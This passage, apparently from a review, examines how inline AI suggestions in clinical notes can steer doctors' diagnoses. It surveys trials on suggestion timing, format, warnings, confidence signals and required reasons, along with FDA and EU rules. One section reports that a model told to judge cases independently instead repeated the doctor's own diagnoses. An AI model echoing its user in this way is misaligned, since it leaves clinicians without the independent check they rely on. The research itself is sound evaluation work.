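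Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some users always have the tool, some never do, and the rest either gain or lose it at staggered dates. Comparing new users with people who have never had the tool gives its immediate effect. Comparing long-term users with new ones gives the effect of habit, and the two add up to the overall effect. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with those who never had it shows whether their unaided judgment has changed. The trial needs many users because each comparison includes only some of them. A small department that wants only the overall effect would do better to give the tool to a random half of its staff throughout.

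The analysis assumes the tool doesn't change during the trial, so a supplier's update could spoil the comparison. Colleagues can also influence each other. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which compared clinicians with and without a live AI tool, one clinician said better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". If clinicians without the tool read notes written with it, the comparison will understate the tool's effect.

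The second check compares the spread of recorded diagnoses with and without suggestions. Testers can count how many different diagnoses doctors record for patients with chest pain, and how often each appears. Steered doctors may favour a few diagnoses that the model suggests often, just as people who wrote about social media with an assistant covered fewer topics. But the spread can also narrow because doctors are right more often, or change because of a flu season or new billing rules. An unchanged spread is weak evidence of safety, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

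The third check is how quickly users accept suggestions. A doctor who accepts a 24-word plan half a second after it appears cannot have read it. But she may read a single word at a glance, and she will accept it quickly if she was about to type it. A slow acceptance may mean that she thought carefully or that she was interrupted. In the primary care study, visits with the AI tool took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it, but the extra time alone doesn't show that clinicians were checking its advice. A more useful test is to compare acceptance times for suggestions that later proved right and wrong. If the times are the same, users are probably not examining the doubtful suggestions more closely.

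The fourth check is to look at what users change after accepting a suggestion. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared passages that clinicians had edited in AI-drafted notes with the original drafts. The clinicians added words of doubt, such as "possible", more often than they removed them. That suggests some scrutiny, but a doctor who changes "musculoskeletal pain" to "possibly musculoskeletal pain" has kept the suggested diagnosis. The social media writers also often kept the assistant's main idea when they edited. Reviewers should therefore sort edits by whether they changed the wording, the certainty, the diagnosis or the plan, rather than just count them. Even then, they can't tell whether an unedited suggestion steered the doctor, who might have written the same thing without it.

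### The ethics of planting errors

Testers should plant errors only in written cases, never in real patients' notes, where the errors could harm a patient and other doctors might copy them into later notes. After release, the tool will make enough mistakes of its own to study.

Testing with written cases still carries some risk for the users. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, volunteers kept making an AI's mistakes after they stopped seeing its labels. Users should therefore see every wrong suggestion again at the end of the session, with the right answer and an explanation, before they return to their patients.

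Consent is harder, because users who know exactly what the test involves will look out for errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the public registration of the trial in Pakistan that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, describes a reasonable compromise. An ethics board approved the trial, and the registration disclosed that some advice would be deliberately flawed, but the researchers hid that this applied to three of the six cases. A hospital can likewise tell its staff that some suggestions will be wrong without saying which. This may make them more careful than they would be on a ward, so the test will tend to understate the steering. Managers should see only group results, since doctors who fear for their jobs will be more careful still.

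Withholding suggestions is easier to justify at first, because the doctor works as she did before the tool arrived. It becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that the tool helps. In the worked example, hiding the suggestions for 1,000 patients would mean about 70 fewer correct diagnoses, so the testers should withhold no more suggestions than the test needs and decide in advance when to stop.

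## Choosing when, where and in what form suggestions appear

If a test shows that a tool is steering doctors towards wrong diagnoses, the supplier can improve the model or change when suggestions appear, what triggers them, where they go on the screen, how many there are and which parts of the note they cover. Researchers have compared timings with clinicians, but they used panels and chat windows instead of inline suggestions. The evidence on the other choices is thinner, and some of it comes from ordinary writers rather than clinicians.

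### Before or after the doctor's own answer

Letting doctors record a diagnosis before they see the software's seems like a natural remedy for anchoring, because their first answer can't have started from the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* with 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

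Some doctors gave the case to a customised version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. The others first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and either revised their answers or kept them. The model could also show a table that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticised each one.

| | Model first | Doctor first |
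|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 27 | 43 |
| Cases completed | 108 | 146 |
| Average score before seeing the model's analysis | not recorded | 75% |
| Average final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Doctors scored higher with AI than without it, whether they answered before or after reading the model's output. Those who read it first scored three points higher than those who answered first, but this gap may be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 1.7-point advantage for answering first to a 7.6-point advantage for reading first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who read the output first scored 8.9% better. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary comparisons.

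The model averaged 87% alone, so doctors who followed it closely usually gained. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its analysis. The trial therefore suggests that answering first brings no benefit when the AI is better than the doctor, but it can't show how much answering first protects doctors when the AI is wrong.

Answering first does have the practical advantage of leaving a record of the unaided judgment. Everett and colleagues found that after doctors read the model's output, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 doctor-first cases and fell in 12. Nobody can count such changes for doctors who read the output first. A hospital that asked for the doctor's own diagnosis before showing a suggestion could measure steering in routine work. Doctors might become careless with their first answers, though, once they knew that a second opinion always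 followed.

An earlier experiment did distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The gap was 11 points for findings that did not need urgent care and 2 points for critical ones, perhaps because the radiologists thought harder about the critical ones.

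For findings on which experts seldom disagree, radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately were slightly more accurate than those who saw it later when the AI was right (96% against 94%), and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). If those differences were exact, showing the AI's answer first would be better whenever the AI was right more than two thirds of the time, because accuracy would rise by two points when it was right and fall by four when it was wrong. With so few radiologists, the differences could easily be chance, but the calculation shows why the best order depends on how often a tool is right.

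Radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's hardly ever changed them. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgments, and those 70 were 5% of the judgments on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate overall, so they probably passed up some good advice, as general practitioners did when they saw a list of diagnoses late. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study revised far more, perhaps because they saw a critique of each of their diagnoses, while the radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage.

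*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders on a larger scale. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin conditions. Final accuracy did not differ between the orders in either experiment. But putting the AI first tended to increase the share of people whose only correct answers were on images the AI also got right.

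Among the doctors, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in those who also read explanations from a language model. Xu and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they call it clear evidence for letting clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. Each of the eight groups had only about 19 doctors, so 19 points is three or four people. Without AI, the doctors also named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, and this measure doesn't distinguish a doctor the AI misled from one who would have missed the hard images anyway.

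Specialists who have seen an AI raise false alarms also tend to favour reading the case before seeing its suggestions. In an essay in Time, Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University test of a tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. The tool helped expert radiologists find subtle spots but often mistook harmless blurs for dangerous spots. The Duke team advised radiologists to read the scan carefully before using the tool as a second opinion.

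### Models that repeat the doctor's answer

A model's second opinion is of little use if it copies the doctor's answer. Everett and colleagues had told their model to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written. To check whether it did, they took 29 answers it gave after receiving a doctor's unaided diagnoses and 29 it gave on the same cases without them. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. The researchers ran this check after noticing the problem in the transcripts, and the samples are small, but a difference of 14 cases to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

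Inline suggestions are especially exposed to this problem because the model bases them on the text so far. Suppose the emergency doctor must write her assessment before the software offers anything. If she writes "chest pain, likely muscle strain", the most likely continuation is something like "after lifting furniture, reassure and discharge". Although she answered first, the suggestion gives her more reason to stop considering other diagnoses.

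The remedy is to run two copies of the model. One completes the clinician's sentences. The other receives the test results and observations but not her assessment, and produces its own diagnosis to show her afterwards. In the trial, telling a single model to ignore what it had read did not work reliably. Even the second copy would not be fully independent if it relied on her notes, because she chose which facts to type.

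*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining the separate judgments of a person and an AI improves accuracy without showing the person any advice. This method could suit a score or a choice between melanoma and mole. It is harder to see how software could average "musculoskeletal" with "cardiac" in a patient's note, though it could ask a colleague to look when the person and the AI disagreed.

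### Automatically or only on request

Most inline tools offer text whenever the writer pauses, but a tool can instead wait until she presses a key. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments on cognitive forcing in which people got the AI's help only if they asked for it, or had to wait for a deliberately slow program. These designs improved people's performance and made them rely less on the AI, but people took longer.

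The larger drawback of showing suggestions only on request is that many doctors never ask for them. The junior doctors in the children's clinic, for example, rarely consulted their diagnostic program. A doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask and gets no help, while one who is unsure will ask when a wrong answer can sway her most. Showing suggestions only on request therefore protects people mainly by reducing how often they see suggestions, whether right or wrong.

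A tool could also choose automatically when to show suggestions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not raise their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. The combination worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, while low-confidence advice from the AI did harm. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, proposed showing AI assistance only when clinicians are unsure.

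Pauses in a doctor's typing give software poor evidence of whether she is uncertain. She may have paused because the case is puzzling or because a nurse asked her a question. The words "cause unclear" in her note would be a better signal, and so would a button that marks a diagnosis as provisional.

Software can detect disagreement more easily than doubt. It could show the diagnosis from the separate copy of the model only when it differs from the doctor's. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar, with a short rationale in routine cases and fuller evidence when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Staying silent when the diagnoses match would interrupt doctors less often, but they would soon learn that silence means agreement, and some would treat it as confirmation.

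### At the cursor or at the side

Inline assistants usually both help people express ideas they already have and give them new ones. Bhat and colleagues advise designers to separate these two functions. They recommend inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear. Suggestions that could change the topic or the writer's position should appear less often and further from the text, such as in a sidebar, where she can look at them when she chooses.

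The advice follows from what the social media writers said about being interrupted, but Bhat and colleagues did not test it or build the sidebar. They leave testing less frequent and more distant suggestions to future research. The nearest comparison is in the 2026 experiments on ordinary writers, where a fixed list of the model's arguments shifted views less than suggestions did. The list differed from the suggestions in more than position, so we can't tell how much moving suggestions to the side would reduce their influence.

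Wrong advice also misleads clinicians when it appears away from the cursor, as the biased ratings did in the American trial on respiratory failure. Moving the suggestion "musculoskeletal" from the sentence to a sidebar may therefore weaken its effect but is unlikely to eliminate it.

The sidebar is also slower than inline suggestions, because the doctor has to look away and then type or insert the text. But it has room for several diagnoses and the results that support them, which would clutter a sentence.

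Software needs a usable definition of "when the direction is clear". The direction is still open after "chest pain, likely" but clear after "chest pain, likely musculosk". One letter may not be enough. The eye-clinic model completed "D" as "D/c", for discharge, but "D" could also be the start of "drops". A cautious rule for the assessment field would be to complete a word only when the typed letters fit a single diagnosis.

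Xu and colleagues' experiment contained a simple version of such a tool. As the doctors typed a diagnosis, the text box matched their letters against a list of 445 skin diseases and offered to complete the name. It had no information about the patient, so its suggestions didn't depend on the case. Because every doctor had it, the experiment can't show whether it influenced anyone, but a dictionary of this kind can save typing without favouring the most likely disease. The order of the matches still matters, because putting the most common disease at the top would again amount to advice.

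### One completion or several

Bhat and colleagues argue that a single polished completion can feel like the default way to continue, and they recommend offering alternatives and showing how each would change the surrounding text. Similarly, to broaden doctors' thinking, Everett and colleagues set their model to list five diagnoses and seven next steps, although the doctors had to name only three of each. In trials with general practitioners, long lists of diagnoses helped when they appeared early, but the trials did not compare them with single suggestions.

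When software offers several suggestions, they should express different judgments. If it shows the model's three most probable continuations of "chest pain, likely", the doctor may see "musculoskeletal", "muscular" and "due to muscle strain", and could easily mistake three wordings of one diagnosis for three independent opinions supporting it. The designer should have the model suggest different diagnoses, and in emergency medicine one of them should be the most dangerous condition that fits the facts. The menu might then read "musculoskeletal", "cardiac" and "cause not yet clear". The last option lets her leave the question open with the same single keypress, which ordinary autocomplete rarely allows.

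Several options take longer to read and choose from than one, and Bhat and colleagues note that designers of older text-entry systems generally avoided extensive suggestions for this reason. Showing alternatives also puts wrong answers in front of doctors who would have been right. In an invented example, a tool's first choice is correct for 80 of 100 patients, and one of its three choices is correct for 95. Listing all three shows the doctor the right diagnosis in 15 more cases, but it adds two wrong ones in the 80 cases where the first choice was already correct. She benefits only if she can tell the right diagnosis from the wrong ones, and if a cardiac diagnosis is always on the list, she may order needless tests.

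### Completing the facts and leaving the diagnosis blank

The most restrictive option is to let the software complete only settled facts, such as the patient's medicines, past operations and test results, and to switch it off in the diagnosis or assessment field. The doctor then writes every recorded judgment herself. This fits Bhat and colleagues' advice, since a blood pressure reading contains no judgment that a suggestion could steer, and the software can check what it inserts against the record.

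Facts and judgments can be hard to separate. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever. When a doctor objected, the model agreed that this was technically not a fever, which American health authorities define as 100.4°F or higher. "Fever" was the model's interpretation of the temperature. A tool that inserts values and leaves the labels to the doctor avoids this kind of error.

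The selection of facts can also steer a clinician's judgment. If the software completes the history with only the facts that fit a strained muscle, the note suggests that diagnosis even though the diagnosis field is empty. Using the same template for every patient with chest pain, with missing items marked "not assessed", would reduce this risk because the model would no longer select what to mention.

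Leaving the diagnosis blank also gives up the help a good model could provide. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians with AI support included the right disease in their top three diagnoses in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases, against 37.2% without it. Clinicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the worked example of a tool that is right nine times in ten, an empty field would prevent 20 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients but lose 90 right ones.

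The case for a blank field depends on how good the model is at diagnosis and how serious its errors are. A hospital that has measured neither has good reason to start with a blank field, because it lets doctors work as they did before. A compromise is to leave the field empty until the doctor has written her assessment, then show an independent second opinion beside it. Researchers have tried several parts of this approach separately, but nobody has tested them together on doctors writing notes.

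Each restriction can also make the tool less popular. The veterinary radiologists who had to answer before seeing the AI's output rated it as less useful than those who saw it immediately, and were less likely to feel that it made them faster or more confident. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, about 95% of the doctors in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, though people who volunteer for such a trial probably like AI already. Automatic suggestions can put people off too. More than half of the junior doctors at Freiburg did not keep using the software there.

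A comparison of two designs should count everyone who was given the tool, including those who switched it off. Suppose one design raises its users' scores by 8 points but only 40% keep it on, while another raises them by 5 points and 80% keep it on. If the people who switch it off gain nothing, the first raises the department's average score by 3.2 points and the second by 4.

### What regulators ask for

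The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for professionals, which can include suggestion tools, from the US definition of a medical device. Two of the conditions affect design. The software must support the professional's decision or offer recommendations, and she must be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

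In 2022 the FDA interpreted the first of these conditions as requiring exempt software to offer a list of options. Its guidance treated software with a single, specific output as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Critics objected that developers had to invent choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course, as the American law firm Covington recounts in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026).

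The FDA issued its current, more lenient guidance in January 2026, and its officials Faruq and Deoras presented it to the public in March in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). If "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets every other condition, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. The law firms Cooley and Covington describe the change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that software with a single recommendation can now fall outside the device category. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the FDA has kept its reading of the law and has only promised not to enforce it in these cases. It also points out that the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is appropriate.

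In the chest pain note, a tool that offers only "musculoskeletal" in grey after "chest pain, likely" would seem to fit the new exception badly, because more than one diagnosis is almost always appropriate there. It also doesn't show the basis for its suggestion. A menu of different diagnoses, each linked to the results behind it, looks easier to defend. The guidance is more favorable to software that works from conclusions the professional has already reached. One of its examples, which Covington describes, is software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a proposed summary for the report. Small differences in what the software does can change how the guidance applies, so a supplier needs a lawyer's opinion on its own product.

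Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of what it calls automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This applies especially to systems that give information or recommendations for decisions that people will take. The overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

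Software that suggests diagnoses will often be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because European law usually treats it as a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Software that only completes prose may not be a medical device, so offering no suggestions in the assessment field can change a product's legal position as well as its effect on doctors. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, so suppliers should check which date now applies.

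An inline suggestion almost automatically meets the requirement that people can override the output, since the doctor can just keep typing. Awareness also seems to be a weak safeguard, because warnings failed in the 2026 experiments on ordinary writers.

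## Whether warnings, training and required reasons help users resist

The European rule is based on the assumption that people who know about automation bias can resist it. A supplier can act on this assumption cheaply by warning or training users, or it can require more of them, such as a written reason for each choice. To work, any of these measures must lead users to reject more wrong suggestions while still accepting right ones.

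### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings on students and online volunteers, using the same kind of invented disease and coloured cells as in their earlier work. Participants judged 60 images with an AI's label above each one. The label was always wrong for the ten images with one mixture of cells. Participants then judged 25 images without labels, five of which had that mixture.

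In the first experiment, 175 students read one of three descriptions of the AI. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was about 17%. In the second experiment, about half of 198 volunteers read a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 volunteers and added a group who read the warning but never saw labels.

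| Share of misleading images misjudged | With the AI's labels | After the labels stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| First experiment: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second experiment: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Second experiment: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| Third experiment: no warning | 35% | 24% |
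| Third experiment: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: warned, never saw labels | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that people are safer when they hear about a system's errors than about its successes, but the evidence is thin. The students told "20% wrong" did significantly better than those told nothing, but only in the second half of the labelled images. They did not differ significantly from the students told "80% correct". A supplier may as well state the error rate, since doing so is easy and the results slightly favour it, but the experiment doesn't show that the wording matters.

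The second and third experiments used the same warning. While the labels were on, it cut errors by nearly half in one experiment and hardly at all in the other. In the pooled data, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so the warning may remove a quarter of the errors. People who were warned still made several times as many errors as people who had never seen the labels.

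Vicente and Matute give more weight to the results after the labels stopped. In the third experiment, the warned group's errors then no longer differed significantly from those of people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group's errors still differed. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other at that point.

Warnings may not work by giving people information. The students who had read nothing about accuracy followed the wrong labels most often, yet they later estimated that 22% of the labels were wrong, which was closer to the truth than either informed group's estimate. A warning given at the start may instead make people look harder at the images.

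On images that the AI had labelled correctly, people who had been warned made no more mistakes than those who hadn't. This doesn't show that warned people still use correct suggestions, because the task was so easy that they could ignore a correct label and still get the answer right. A doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis may get it wrong if she ignores a correct suggestion. Vicente and Matute cite research in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less.

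### Why a warning might work for cells and not for opinions

Warnings made no detectable difference in the 2026 autocomplete experiment. One obvious reason is that people can't check an opinion the way they can check a label by looking at the cells again. Someone who doubts a suggestion about the death penalty can only ask herself whether she agrees with it, and by then the suggestion may have affected her answer.

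Warnings can protect opinions, though, at least in open argument with a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a short conversation with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had told to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

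Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Their agreement fell by only 0.93 points, and by 0.86 when the warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This stronger warning removed 28% of the chatbot's effect. Both versions reduced the effect significantly more than a notice that AI models have unspecified biases, which the companies try to correct.

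That result suggests a warning should tell people which way the advice leans. Research on misinformation is consistent with this. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) examines how people go on using false information after a correction. A detailed warning about this effect reduced it more than a general reminder that facts are not always checked. As Naaman describes it, the warning in the autocomplete experiment told people that the AI was biased, which is closer to the general reminder.

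But the political warning fails the second test. The chatbot argued for the view that economists agree on, so people who resisted it kept their mistaken views. Among participants who had strongly held the mistaken view, 34.4% abandoned it when given no warning and 22.1% when given the stronger warning. The transcripts show that those given the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and afterwards they were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions. If a hospital told its doctors "this software leans towards harmless diagnoses", they might likewise argue against a suggestion of "musculoskeletal" even when the patient had only strained a muscle.

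The timing of the warning can't explain the whole difference, because Vicente and Matute also gave theirs once, before the task. Timing may still matter, since people easily forget a sentence they read ten minutes earlier.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. The general warning about cells and the political warnings each reduced the effect by roughly a quarter, and the autocomplete experiment was probably too small to reliably detect a reduction of that size.

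One experiment could separate these explanations. All participants would use the same editor, half to write up cases with known answers and half to write about public questions. Within each half, some would get no warning, some a general warning, and some a warning that named the direction of the slant. The warnings would appear either once at the start or beside every suggestion. If warnings helped only on the cases, the deciding factor would be whether errors can be checked. If naming the direction helped on both, the deciding factor would be the information in the warning. Some suggestions would have to be sound so that researchers could distinguish better judgment from indiscriminate rejection.

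### A traffic light beside the advice

The same warning on every suggestion doesn't help a doctor decide which one to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a signal that changes from case to case. The 72 doctors, all of whom had training in AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation on each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

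One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and, for each case, a percentage with a coloured light. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The group that saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, and the data are compatible with a gain of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

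According to the trial's public registration, three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it is higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. If the stated accuracy is 80%, for example, ratings of 95, 95 and 40 average about 77, so the light is red. Ratings of 95, 95 and 70 average about 87, so the light is orange even though one model's rating is below the stated accuracy.

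The reported gain covers all six cases together, so it can't show whether the doctors both rejected flawed advice and accepted sound advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, the signals raised scores by about 15 points on each. But some of it may have come from doctors accepting sound advice more readily, and a red light on sound advice may have lowered some scores, which the average would hide. The doctors also got the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial can't show which helped. The accuracy figure was a poor guide to this session, in which half the recommendations were wrong.

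The light is also advice, and it can be wrong. GPT-5.1 was one of its three judges, so in ordinary use the model would help judge its own output. The other two models may miss the same errors, since models from different companies often have similar biases. Errors that researchers plant are probably easier for other models to spot than the errors models make on their own, as the automated checks on database answers showed. The trial may therefore overstate how well the light works.

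Even a good warning light gives many false alarms when the tool is usually right. The tool in the worked example is right for 900 patients in 1,000. If its light turned red for 70% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones, it would be red for 70 wrong suggestions and 90 right ones. The other 30 wrong suggestions would appear without a red light, and doctors might check those less carefully than if there were no light.

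An inline tool could instead hide any suggestion that would have been red. By the accuracy figures in that example, this would prevent 14 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients and lose 9 right ones. The net gain is small, but it doesn't depend on doctors interpreting a colour correctly while they type.

### Training

The doctors in that trial needed at least ten hours of instruction in language models to take part. Like the earlier trial in Pakistan, it had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show how much the instruction helped.

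Researchers have more experience training doctors to notice their own biases. Cognitive forcing originally meant learning to recognise situations where intuition often fails and deliberately switching to slower analysis. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed results. In a randomised trial by Jenkins, mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer of them in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. Emergency medicine residents who went through simulated traps said afterwards that they knew more about the strategies. But Sherbino found that training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

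The cases in Jenkins's trial were designed to test for specific errors, so the training may have prepared people better for that test than for work on a ward. Training also relies on a busy doctor to notice that she is in one of the situations she was warned about, and a doctor who has settled on "musculoskeletal" has no particular reason to suspect that she is.

### Asking for a reason

Software can interrupt the doctor without relying on her to notice anything. In earlier experiments on cognitive forcing, people who had to wait for an AI's advice or ask for it used it more critically. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, instead required participants to write a reason for each decision. The participants were students on a data science course at an American university, but the suggestions concerned their own text, so the task was closer to ordinary editing than judging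 cells is.

Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggested revisions, all shown at once. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. The four flawed suggestions were an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, a mistaken reading of the possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. A control group of 65 students clicked to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

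Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the control group. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between their acceptance of sound and flawed suggestions was 45 points, compared with 16 in the control group. Of the remedies discussed here, only this one clearly passed both tests in the same experiment.

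A third group could accept all eight suggestions with one click, as in many commercial tools, and 32% did. Of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted all eight. Inline suggestions already require a keypress each, and this result suggests that separate keypresses don't make people judge each one on its merits. Of the students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted all eight.

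The design can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of spending longer on the decision. Being asked for a reason may also have made participants suspect that something was wrong. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec reply that a hint alone should have reduced acceptance of the sound suggestions too. That is a fair point, but perhaps the flawed suggestions were easier to doubt on a second look. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than in ordinary use, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to how often people accept suggestions from real tools.

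Many of the reasons students gave were poor. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague praise, such as "it's reasonable" or "worth adding". Some students repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion. Others rejected every flawed suggestion with "Not really necessary", which was correct but may have involved no thought.

Some students rightly rejected the invented theory, but for bad reasons. The most common objection was that it contradicted the proposal or was irrelevant to it. Of the 24 students who objected in this way, 18 gave no other reason, so they showed no sign of having noticed that the theory was false. Only 14 students mentioned a factual problem. A student who rejects evidence because it contradicts her argument will also reject true evidence. A doctor who deletes "cardiac" because it doesn't fit with a strained muscle makes the same mistake, and her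 reason would look sensible in a log.

The students who spotted the invention mostly checked the source or already knew the field. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec worry that required reasons will therefore help the best-prepared users most. Doctors may be better placed than students, because lack of knowledge was a rare cause of diagnostic errors in Graber and colleagues' review, while stopping too early was a common one. A question that makes doctors use what they already know is aimed at the more common problem.

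The method would need changes to work with inline suggestions. The students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so neither choice was easier. A doctor, however, can ignore an inline suggestion without doing anything. If the software asked for a reason only when she pressed Tab, she could avoid the question by typing the suggested word, "musculoskeletal", herself. The acceptance rate would fall, which a supplier might mistake for success, but the suggestion would still have steered her. It would be better to ask her to justify the diagnosis she records, whether she accepted the suggestion or typed the word.

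Giving reasons also takes time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time to decide on all eight was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, a doctor who met five suggestions in each of 30 notes a day would spend an extra 55 minutes, which is more than most of these tools are likely to save.

### Making the doctor argue against her own diagnosis

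A "why?" box encourages the doctor to defend her choice. After accepting "musculoskeletal", she can write that the man moved furniture and has sore ribs, which is true but may make her surer of a diagnosis she hasn't checked. In structured reflection, she also has to consider evidence against the diagnosis. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the usual procedure, in which the doctor reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect but hasn't found. She then names alternative diagnoses and does the same for each.

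In the chest pain note, she would have to write in the second list that the pain eased when the man sat down, the detail that her accepted sentence left out. The list for a heart attack would then show that nobody had yet done the blood test.

Two reviews cited in *Learning deliberate reflection* found deliberate reflection to be among the most consistently successful ways to make diagnoses more accurate. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, it helped students diagnose skin conditions but hardly changed their confidence, so their confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right.

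Other trials found no improvement in accuracy. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had 186 students diagnose invented cases either from first impressions or after short or long guided reflection. Neither kind of reflection made them more accurate. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) gave medical professionals a mnemonic, SLOW, to slow them down while they worked on cases written to induce bias. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, it made no difference to accuracy.

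Lambe and colleagues also gave students specific steps, so the difference between specific steps and a general instruction to slow down may not explain the mixed results. Reflection may help mainly when the person knows the right disease but hasn't thought of it, which would be true of students less often, but the studies don't settle this.

They also tested people's own first diagnoses, not wrong ones offered by software. The first trial in Pakistan comes closer to testing whether reflection protects doctors from wrong suggestions. Its doctors had to set out evidence for and against the diagnoses they considered, and planted errors still lowered their scores. A chatbot can fill in such a list as easily as it can name a disease. Reflection probably protects a doctor from a suggestion only if she does it before she sees the suggestion, or at least without the software's help.

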